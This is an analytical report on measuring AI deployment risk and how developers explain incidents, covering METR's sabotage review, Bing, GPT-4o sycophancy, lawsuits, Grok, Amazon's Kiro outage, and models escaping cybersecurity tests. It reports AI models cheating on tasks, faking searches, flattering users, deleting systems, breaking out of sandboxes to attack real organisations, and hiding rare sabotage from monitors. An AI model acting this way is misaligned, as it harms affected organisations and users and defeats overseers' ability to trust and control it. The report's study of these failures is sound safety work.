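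The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The researchers also tested whether Claude would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down when given different instructions about its role. Forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. However, this test used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it has real tasks and tools.

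A large deployment can also produce failures even when no single question is very risky. If people ask a million questions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is about 63%. Forecasts of this combined risk were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

The main limitation is that Jones and colleagues drew the test questions and the "deployment" questions from the same source. In practice, attackers change their questions when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a model as it improves. The researchers also checked forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect the line to hold beyond that, but going from 1,000 test questions to 100 million conversations a day is a 100,000-fold increase.

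Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, partly address this problem by using real conversations. They take a user's conversation with an earlier model, remove identifying details, delete everything after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they run the same checks on real traffic, which can publicly show that the forecast was wrong. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

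When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, cover only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those categories, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests. But for the one release that the researchers forecast without looking at the results, the method did no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. The researchers traced most of that error to differences between their simulation and the real product, which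 they may be able to fix.

The simulation is also too small to reliably include the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including one. At 100 million conversations a day, the real system would produce about ten daily.

Two newer methods can measure rarer events, but for narrower questions. A harmful answer that a model gives once in 10,000 times will usually not appear in a sample of 500. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that alters the model's internal signals to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for how much less likely the original model was to give each answer. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate probabilities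 of about one in 10,000. Each estimate applies to one question, so a developer would still need to know which questions people will ask.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. A one-in-10,000 event, for instance, can be treated as four steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. They find the prompts that produce the worst tenth of answers, search for similar prompts that produce even worse answers, and repeat. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often a model produces extremely long answers. But they generate the prompts from random numbers, and warn that the probabilities are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often real users would see the behaviour.

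### "It has been in use without serious incident"

Public use gives a model's developer a much larger sample than any test could, and the conversations come from real users, which removes the biggest weakness of a laboratory test. If a billion conversations pass without a catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper limit of three in a billion on the rate of catastrophes per conversation. Makers of self-driving cars reason similarly from miles driven.

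In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, and relied partly on the model's record in public use. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations".

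The record mattered because METR thought some of Anthropic's other evidence was weak. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios, which METR expected the model to recognise as tests. METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. For example, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs in one set of long programming tasks. Anthropic cited a survey of 16 employees to show that the model's abilities were limited. None thought the model could soon replace a junior researcher, but five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up.

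A clean record is stronger evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably have caused an incident by now. Suppose a reviewer thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If a dangerous model would have had a 50% chance of causing a visible incident by now, the clean record lowers the reviewer's estimate to about 5%. If that chance was only 2%, the estimate falls to 9.8%.

The weeks without "dramatic new capability demonstrations" are fairly good evidence against such capabilities, because many people try to get the most out of a new model and those who succeed usually want others to know. The lack of major incidents is also useful evidence against crude sabotage, such as a model copying itself onto outside computers and causing obvious damage there.

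The clean record is much weaker evidence against slow or hidden sabotage. METR found that for three routes to catastrophe, Anthropic's case depended most on the doubtful assessment: doing safety research slightly badly on purpose, corrupting the training data of future models, and influencing decisions inside major governments. A model could do any of these for weeks without causing an incident that the public would hear about, so the clean record does little to make up for the doubtful assessment.

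A model might also fail rarely on purpose. Anthropic tested whether a model can misbehave so rarely that the behaviour never appears in testing but does appear in a large deployment. Opus 4.6 did badly on the test, but Anthropic had little confidence in the result because it had not drawn out the model's best performance. METR recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from about 10% of activity to nearly all of it. The record could look clean even if incidents occurred in the unmonitored activity.

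A clean record also covers only the past deployment level. A year without incidents among 100 pharmacists is weak evidence about use by 100 million members of the public, and a record from a model that could only write text is weak evidence about the same model once it can spend money or run programs. METR used the record to supplement other evidence about a model it already thought was low-risk. That was reasonable, but a few weeks without incidents could not have supported the conclusion alone.

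### Bing and the length of conversations

In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot as part of its search engine, Bing, to a limited group of users in more than 169 countries. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released to the public. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the company began testing GPT-4 with OpenAI in late summer 2022 by deliberately trying to produce harmful answers, then ran several more rounds of tests on the finished product before the release.

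Early users nevertheless found that the chatbot could become hostile or strange. It argued with people, planned ways around its restrictions and tried to persuade a *New York Times* columnist to leave his marriage, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*.

About a week after the launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported problems in sessions of 15 or more questions. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and it sometimes copied the user's tone. Some people had chatted for two hours, and Microsoft had not fully foreseen that people would use a search engine for entertainment. The post also reported that 71% of users' ratings of answers were positive, so general approval had not revealed the problem.

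On 17 February, Microsoft limited each session to five turns (a turn is a question and a reply) and each user to 50 turns a day. It explained that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The limits reduced how much people could use the system without changing the underlying model. The five-turn limit was far below the 15 questions at which Microsoft had noticed problems, which left a margin for error.

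Four days later, Microsoft wrote that such long sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing". It had released the product to a limited group to find unusual uses, and in that respect the preview worked. But users wanted longer conversations back, and Microsoft soon raised the limit to six turns. By 14 March the limit was 15 turns a session and 150 a day, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Sidebar In Stable Edge Browser & Bing Chat Limits Increase* (2023).

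### The sycophancy update

OpenAI made an error in April 2025 because it measured the wrong thing. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, which meant that it flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

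OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, and that the small number of real users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could confirm or refute their impression. It chose to trust the users' response, and later described this as "the wrong call".

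A trial with a million users instead of a few thousand would only have made OpenAI more certain of the same misleading result. People often enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model tends to score well when the measure is whether users like it. The training had a similar weakness. OpenAI had begun to reward the model for replies that users gave a thumbs-up, and it believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

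The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. They included questions about suicide and health, but not the slower harm a model can do by agreeing with a vulnerable person. OpenAI also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. The safe operating threshold may therefore have fallen even before the update, because a fault can be dangerous to someone seeking personal advice even if it would only irritate a programmer.

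OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

### Safeguards in long conversations

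Four months later, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged another weakness involving conversation length. ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and parts of the model's safety training could "degrade" as a conversation grew. For example, the model might correctly suggest a crisis hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

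Estimates based on short tests are unreliable if failures become more common as conversations get longer. Suppose a model fails in one of every 100,000 conversations of five messages, but in one of every 100 conversations of 500 messages. A developer could test a million short conversations and still not discover that long ones fail 1,000 times as often. The users with the longest conversations may also have the most at stake, because a person in distress may keep returning to the same conversation for weeks.

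OpenAI could have learned part of this from Bing's chatbot. It ran on an OpenAI model that the two companies had tested together, and Microsoft had published its findings about long sessions two and a half years earlier. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Engadget, OpenAI had warned Microsoft not to rush the launch without further training. Microsoft had also observed that the model copied a user's tone, which resembles the later sycophancy problem. It had found, too, that most users approved of the product while it was misbehaving with others.

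However, the two systems failed in different ways. Bing became strange and argumentative, while ChatGPT could lose its safeguards on self-harm. Microsoft attributed Bing's behavior to confusion about which question it was answering. A newer model might have avoided that confusion without being safer in a crisis. A five-turn limit would also have made ChatGPT useless for many tasks people wanted it for. OpenAI could not have predicted the exact failure from Bing, but it had good reason to test long conversations before relying on results from short ones.

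By April 2023, Microsoft was using one model to play a user in simulated conversations with Bing. It is unclear when OpenAI began testing long conversations. In August 2025 it said that it had learned of the weakness "over time", without giving a date. In October 2025 it reported using a new set of difficult long conversations for testing. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced new methods for simulating extended conversations about mental health. OpenAI may have run similar tests earlier without publishing them.

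### From percentages to people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first detailed figures on how many users show signs of serious distress. The company called these conversations "extremely rare". In February 2026 it reported more than 900 million weekly users, and at that scale the percentages represent a great many people:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People a week, at 900 million users |
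|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | about 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | about 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 1.35 million |

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) made the same calculation for suicidal planning. The totals assume that the October 2025 rates still applied to the larger number of users. Adding the rows together could count the same person more than once.

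The rates are uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges that its system raises some false alarms, and if it wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, that would be 450,000 people a week. Some people in distress also never say so explicitly. Experts who judged whether ChatGPT had responded well agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

These rates measure distress, not how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many would have been in distress without it, and some may have found it helpful. Families of some users who died by suicide have sued AI companies, but an overall rate cannot establish what caused any one death. The figures do give the number of people for whom a failure could be serious. If ChatGPT responded dangerously to one in 1,000 of those who showed signs of suicidal planning, that would affect about 1,350 people a week.

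The true failure rate is harder to find. On a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the October model gave an acceptable answer 91% of the time, up from 77% for its predecessor. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to cause failures, so the 9% failure rate can't be applied to 1.35 million people. For real traffic, OpenAI reported that unsatisfactory answers on self-harm and suicide had fallen by about 65%, but not how common they were before or after. Its estimate of "over 95% reliability" in long conversations also came from deliberately difficult cases.

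Longer conversations remained a problem in 2026. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, since a request can look harmless without them. In OpenAI's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

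In October 2026 OpenAI published its first figures on teenagers, who spent an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. Fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without stopping, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average is reassuring about most teenagers but is weak evidence about the small group with the longest sessions, in which safeguards are most likely to weaken. OpenAI also reported that nearly half of teenagers' conversations that included a break reminder paused or ended within five minutes. Without a comparison group that saw no reminder, we cannot tell how many would have stopped anyway.

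On the same day, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, reported that ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all when teenage test accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that the testers may have finished before the parental controls took effect, which can take hours. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none had produced a timely alert.

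The reasoning behind the rule of three also works when a safeguard fails in every trial. If 12 properly linked accounts produced no timely alerts, the true rate of timely alerts would probably be below about 22%. If only six of the accounts were properly linked, the limit rises to about 39%. A small test can therefore be strong evidence against a safeguard that is supposed to work nearly every time, provided the testers set up the test correctly.

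## Whom or what do developers blame for incidents?

OpenAI replied to Common Sense Media that the testers may have finished too early, attributing the problem to the people using ChatGPT. Developers also blame attackers, a single employee, chance, a technical glitch and sometimes the model itself. They blame contractors less often, though the testing company Irregular came up in explanations of incidents in 2026.

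A developer that blames its own employee or model is, strictly, making an internal attribution. But if it describes the employee as rogue, or the model as having a will of its own, the fault can seem to lie outside the developer's decisions. A developer may also blame several of these causes in turn, sometimes within a week.

### Users: the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him and offered to help him write a suicide note. OpenAI responded in court on 25 November, arguing that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first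 used it.

OpenAI also blamed the way Adam had used ChatGPT. In its filing, it attributed the harm, "in whole or in part", to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI pointed out that its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else" (Carrier Management, 2025). He said Adam had used ChatGPT in exactly the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

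A chatbot can make things worse for a person who was already at risk for years before using it. The 100 referrals are evidence that a safeguard was working. They also suggest that ChatGPT repeatedly detected that a user was in danger, which makes it harder to call his use unforeseeable. Three months before the filing, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It is also foreseeable that teenagers in distress will break a rule against discussing self-harm.

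The public cannot yet check much of this. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family's complaint quoted selectively from the chats, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

OpenAI changed the product while denying that it had caused the death. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, including alerts when a teenager may be in distress. In February 2026, it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact, whom it would notify if the adult seemed to need support.

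A California court has since grouped Raine with other cases (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The families were still in court in San Francisco on 1 December, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026).

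### A threshold for telling the police

OpenAI has defended a threshold in another set of lawsuits. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI's safety system had flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence, and the company had closed the account in June 2025 without telling the police. The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it concluded that the case fell below its threshold for contacting them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026).

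In November, OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss all 41 suits. Its lawyers argued that the company had no legal duty to warn anyone, and that none of the more than 10,000 messages in the account mentioned the school. They also said the shooter's use had fallen from about 30 messages a day to about three in the months before the attack.

The shooter's guilt does not determine whether OpenAI set its threshold correctly. A company that reported every violent conversation would send the police a huge number of false alarms and expose many harmless people to investigation. A fair judgment of the threshold would require knowing how many accounts looked equally worrying in 2025 and how many of their owners went on to hurt someone. If the allegation about the employees' recommendation is true, it still matters, because people inside the company saw the danger before the shooting.

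### "User error" at Amazon

Amazon introduced Kiro, an AI tool that writes and changes software, in July 2025. That December, an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. According to The Decoder, the *Financial Times* later reported that Kiro had caused the 13-hour outage when it decided to delete and recreate the system.

Amazon replied in early 2026 that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". An engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. The company argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Gizmodo reported that Amazon also called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved".

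A senior employee gave the *Financial Times* a different account. According to The Stack, the employee said that in two recent outages engineers had let an AI agent fix a problem without supervision, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon denied that a second event had affected AWS. The newspaper also reported that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers running them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

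Amazon was probably right that the permissions were a cause, since Kiro could not have deleted the system with narrower ones. But the outage also required something to delete it, and the fact that an engineer could have done so by hand does not show how likely that was. Amazon could have compared how often engineers with the same permissions cause outages with and without Kiro. Its statement included no such comparison, so the claim that Kiro's involvement was a "coincidence" rests on Amazon's assurance.

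The "user" was one of Amazon's own engineers, and Amazon had decided what the engineer and the tool were allowed to do. The explanation therefore places the cause outside Kiro as a product, but not outside Amazon. Gizmodo reported that Amazon had encouraged staff to use Kiro instead of outside tools, which would have increased its deployment inside the company.

Amazon afterwards trained staff and required a second engineer to review access to live systems. The Decoder thought this did not fit well with the claim of user error. The change is consistent with Amazon's account, since a company that blames access controls should fix them, but a company that thought the agent had too much freedom would do the same. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not said whether the new rule covered access by an agent.

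A similar dispute later arose after the *Financial Times* linked several outages of Amazon's shopping site to AI-written code. Amazon said that none of the incidents involved such code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let one user's error spread too far.

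By Amazon's own description, the AI tool's bad advice was one of the steps that led to the outage. The old wiki page, the engineer's trust in the advice and the weak limits on the damage also contributed. Amazon said it had fixed the problem and updated its internal guidance, but denied reports that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools.

### Attackers: Tay and Claude

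Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, head of Microsoft's research division, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). People had indeed set out to corrupt Tay, partly by telling it to repeat what they wrote.

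Lee also took responsibility for not foreseeing the abuse. He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight" about this one. The company had some reason for confidence because about 40 million people in China used its similar chatbot, XiaoIce, but they were a different public on different platforms. Anyone could reach Tay on Twitter, including people who wanted to embarrass it.

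Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes a much better supported case against outsiders. It describes operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people tried to use Claude models for espionage, extortion, fraud and other harm. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it.

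There is strong evidence that the group acted deliberately. It researched its targets, registered false websites and stole documents about military drones over a long period. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to its own servers. Microsoft described the same method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic published its account. Anthropic says its identification of the group is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian hacking group. Anthropic investigated its own product and chose which cases to publish, but readers can check part of its account against other people's work.

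Anthropic blamed the attackers without playing down its product's contribution. It wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored hackers and individuals. It also said it had strengthened its safeguards after each case and shared what it had learned with the authorities.

The attackers used Anthropic's widely available Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. One group of criminals stole an AI access key from a victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Anthropic first described this kind of largely automated attack in November 2025, and by September 2026 had found it among every class of attacker it investigated. So even when a developer is right to blame attackers, its safe operating threshold remains in doubt, because such attacks will continue.

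Anthropic found no misuse of its more capable Fable and Mythos models apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). These models' stronger safeguards may have worked, but the result would look the same if some attackers had escaped notice.

### Grok: a changing explanation

Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that answers people publicly on Musk's social network, X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they asked about something else. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. It then blamed "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. Newsday reported that an employee had made the change at about 3:15 a.m.

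xAI did not name the employee. It did admit an internal weakness, writing that its review process for such changes "was circumvented", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). Even if both explanations were true, a company in which someone can twice rewrite a public chatbot's instructions without permission has a problem with its controls. xAI published Grok's instructions, promised that employees would no longer be able to change them without review, and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

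On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI stopped Grok's text replies that evening. The next day Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated", according to Engadget's *Elon Musk is trying to blame Grok's Nazi rants*. He later also blamed a change on xAI's side, "a system prompt regression that allowed people to manipulate Grok", as PC Gamer reported.

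Days later, the Grok team traced the behaviour to an xAI update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, which had brought obsolete instructions back into use. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* lists some of these instructions, which told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its reply engaging. xAI concluded that the instructions had led Grok to ignore its core values in order to engage users. The company removed the old code and rebuilt the surrounding system.

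Musk's first explanation was partly compatible with this one, since a chatbot that copies the tone of a post is easy to provoke. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that Grok had sometimes made Nazi references without any prompting, which manipulation by users cannot explain. The two explanations also suggest different repairs. If users had been the problem, xAI could have kept the old instructions and trained Grok to resist manipulation or banned the worst offenders. The company found those instructions within days, so its first explanation did not delay the repair for long.

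The following week xAI described two faults in Grok 4, its newest model (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). When someone asked Grok for its surname, it searched the internet and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". The web was an outside source, but the meme existed because of Grok's own posts a week earlier. When someone asked for its opinion, Grok searched for what Musk or xAI had said so that its answer would match theirs. xAI changed the prompts to deal with both faults.

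In the US Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers then asked xAI what had become of the checks it had promised in May, and whether tests before the May and July updates had given any warning. The questions addressed a gap in the earlier explanation, because a rule against unauthorised changes can stop a rogue employee but not a harmful change that the company makes through its normal process.

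In August 2026, users wrote false accusations against Musk and calls for his assassination in their X profiles, then asked Grok to repeat the profiles. Grok repeated them, much as Tay had repeated messages ten years before. Grok's output then attributed the posts to a "prompt-injection glitch", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model processes. X deleted the posts and banned some of the accounts, but xAI issued no formal statement and announced no change to Grok.

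The "glitch" was therefore the chatbot's explanation. A chatbot's account of its own failure is poor evidence because it writes a plausible answer, usually without access to the records an engineer would consult. PolitiFact reports that in July 2025 Grok attributed its antisemitic posts to "an earlier model iteration". xAI investigated and attributed them to the code update instead.

The named culprits changed from one incident to the next, while xAI's control over Grok's instructions came up repeatedly. This points towards an internal cause by Kelley's method of looking for what varies with the event. The comparison is rough, though, because Grok answers in public on a large social network, where people quickly notice and share its failures, and because attackers have used similar injections successfully against other companies' models.

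### "The model did it"

OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 an "unprecedented cyber incident" in which its models had escaped from their test environment although nobody had specifically told them to. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies AI's hacking abilities, wrote more simply that the model had been trying to find the answer to a test problem and had found unknown software bugs that let it out.

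Critics objected to how OpenAI described the incident. Timnit Gebru, who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing", The National reported. She complained that the press was discussing "rogue" models instead of what OpenAI had done. She also objected to the word "partnership" because, by her account, a victim had discovered that OpenAI was behind an attack on it. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, said that if he had committed a computer crime, lawyers, not his marketing team, would have written his press release.

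Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product eats through its container and spills into the neighbourhood. He said people would demand accountability and stronger guardrails after such a spill, rather than admire the chemical.

These critics have a good point about responsibility, because OpenAI trained the model, gave it the task and built the container. Readers who think mainly about how clever the model was may not ask why OpenAI tested it in that environment. The story also advertises the product to customers who want a capable security tool.

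However, the model's behaviour was a real cause. Most software does not look for a way out of its test environment, and a company that left this out would give a misleading account and repair the wrong things. Chaudhry's comparison supports this point, because a chemical company that learns its product dissolves steel has to buy better drums and also change the product or make less of it. Similarly, OpenAI has to consider how it trains its models, and it should assume that the next one will be better at escaping.

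The marketing explanation is also incomplete, because talk of a model that hacks on its own initiative alarms people as well as impressing them. Democratic congressman Greg Casar called the event "extremely alarming" and demanded mandatory safety testing and disclosure, which a company would be unlikely to want from an advertisement.

OpenAI and Amazon took nearly opposite positions on whether AI was to blame. Amazon sells Kiro as a tool that businesses can trust with their software, so it had a commercial reason to deny that AI caused the outage. OpenAI had some reason to emphasise what its model could do. Both accounts may also be accurate, since Amazon's incident involved an ordinary permissions error and OpenAI's involved an attack through previously unknown bugs.

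### Why a public statement is weak evidence of belief

An American plaintiff can generally use a company's own words against it in court, so lawyers have reason to remove anything from its statements that sounds like an admission. Defendants also tend to list every defence they might need, because a court may refuse to hear one they left out. This helps explain the long list of kinds of misuse in the Raine filing. The list shows what OpenAI may want to argue, which may be quite different from what the engineers who work on ChatGPT's safeguards think.

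American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove that a company was negligent, so a company can fix a fault without admitting it. Amazon's peer review and OpenAI's parental controls show that both companies thought improvement was worthwhile, but neither change is an admission of fault.

Concern for reputation has the same effect, since customers may forgive a careless engineer more easily than a product they can't trust. So does time pressure, because reporters want an explanation within hours and an investigation can take days or weeks. Musk blamed manipulation the day after Grok's antisemitic posts, before his company had published any findings. Miller and Ross's argument about expectations suggests he may have believed this, and a hostile user is also easier to notice than an old line of code.

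Some researchers argue that what companies publish shifts or blurs responsibility even when nothing has gone wrong. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, analysed 75 safety documents from three AI companies and found that they spread responsibility among companies, users and governments while leaving accountability unclear. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, cite ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. They argue that such notices shift the work of checking to users, and that public attention to individual behaviour crowds out demands for better design and regulation. They accept that users are sometimes responsible, as when lawyers cite invented cases in court. Both works examine how companies present responsibility to the public, and neither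 measures what company staff believe.

A company's public blame of outsiders may be only weak evidence that it blames them privately. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to blame itself or outsiders in private. Suppose also that the company would publicly blame outsiders 90% of the time if it privately blamed them, and 60% of the time if it privately blamed itself, because it fears lawsuits and lost customers. When the company publicly blames outsiders, the observer's confidence that it means it should rise from 50% to only 60%.

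With the same numbers, a public admission of fault would make the observer 80% confident that the company privately blames itself. Lee's admission of a "critical oversight" is therefore better evidence of what Microsoft believed than his complaint about attackers. However, a company can also admit a small mistake to draw attention away from a larger one.

People within a company may hold different beliefs. Amazon's press office called the AI's involvement a coincidence, while a senior employee called the outages foreseeable. According to the plaintiffs, two reviewers at OpenAI wanted to warn the Canadian police, and the company decided against it. A press statement can hide such disagreements, and the people who write it are often not the people who decide how much access to give a model.

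## How can a developer's explanation of an incident be tested?

An explanation implies a prediction about what would happen without the alleged cause. If a model attacked a real company only because it mistook the company for a fictional one, it should stop when it learns that the company is real. A developer can check this by resampling the episode with only that fact changed. Anthropic did this in the summer of 2026 and withdrew its first explanation about six weeks after publishing it.

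### The July explanation

Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. In these tests, a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice network to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which a Claude model left the exercise and broke into a real organisation's systems.

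Claude Opus 4.7 failed to solve its exercise, then attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and copied its users' data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model lost contact with its target, searched for others and broke into an unrelated company. It later identified the company as real and stopped.

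Anthropic had told all three models that they had no internet access, but the test environment, supplied by the contractor Irregular, was connected to the internet. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure means the model did not behave as its developer intended.) By this account, the models mistook real systems for simulated ones because of what Anthropic had told them. Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, also blamed the set-up, calling it "a clear design fault" in ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*.

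Anthropic wrote that both it and Irregular could have checked the connections and watched the tests more closely, and that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It also said that Mythos 5 had fallen short of ideal behaviour. But its main conclusion depended on what the models had believed, which it inferred from what they wrote.

Five days later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was more cautious about a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during one of its tests. AISI said it was not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

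By 31 August, Anthropic no longer thought operational faults were the whole explanation. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew the July claim and judged the behaviour misaligned. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

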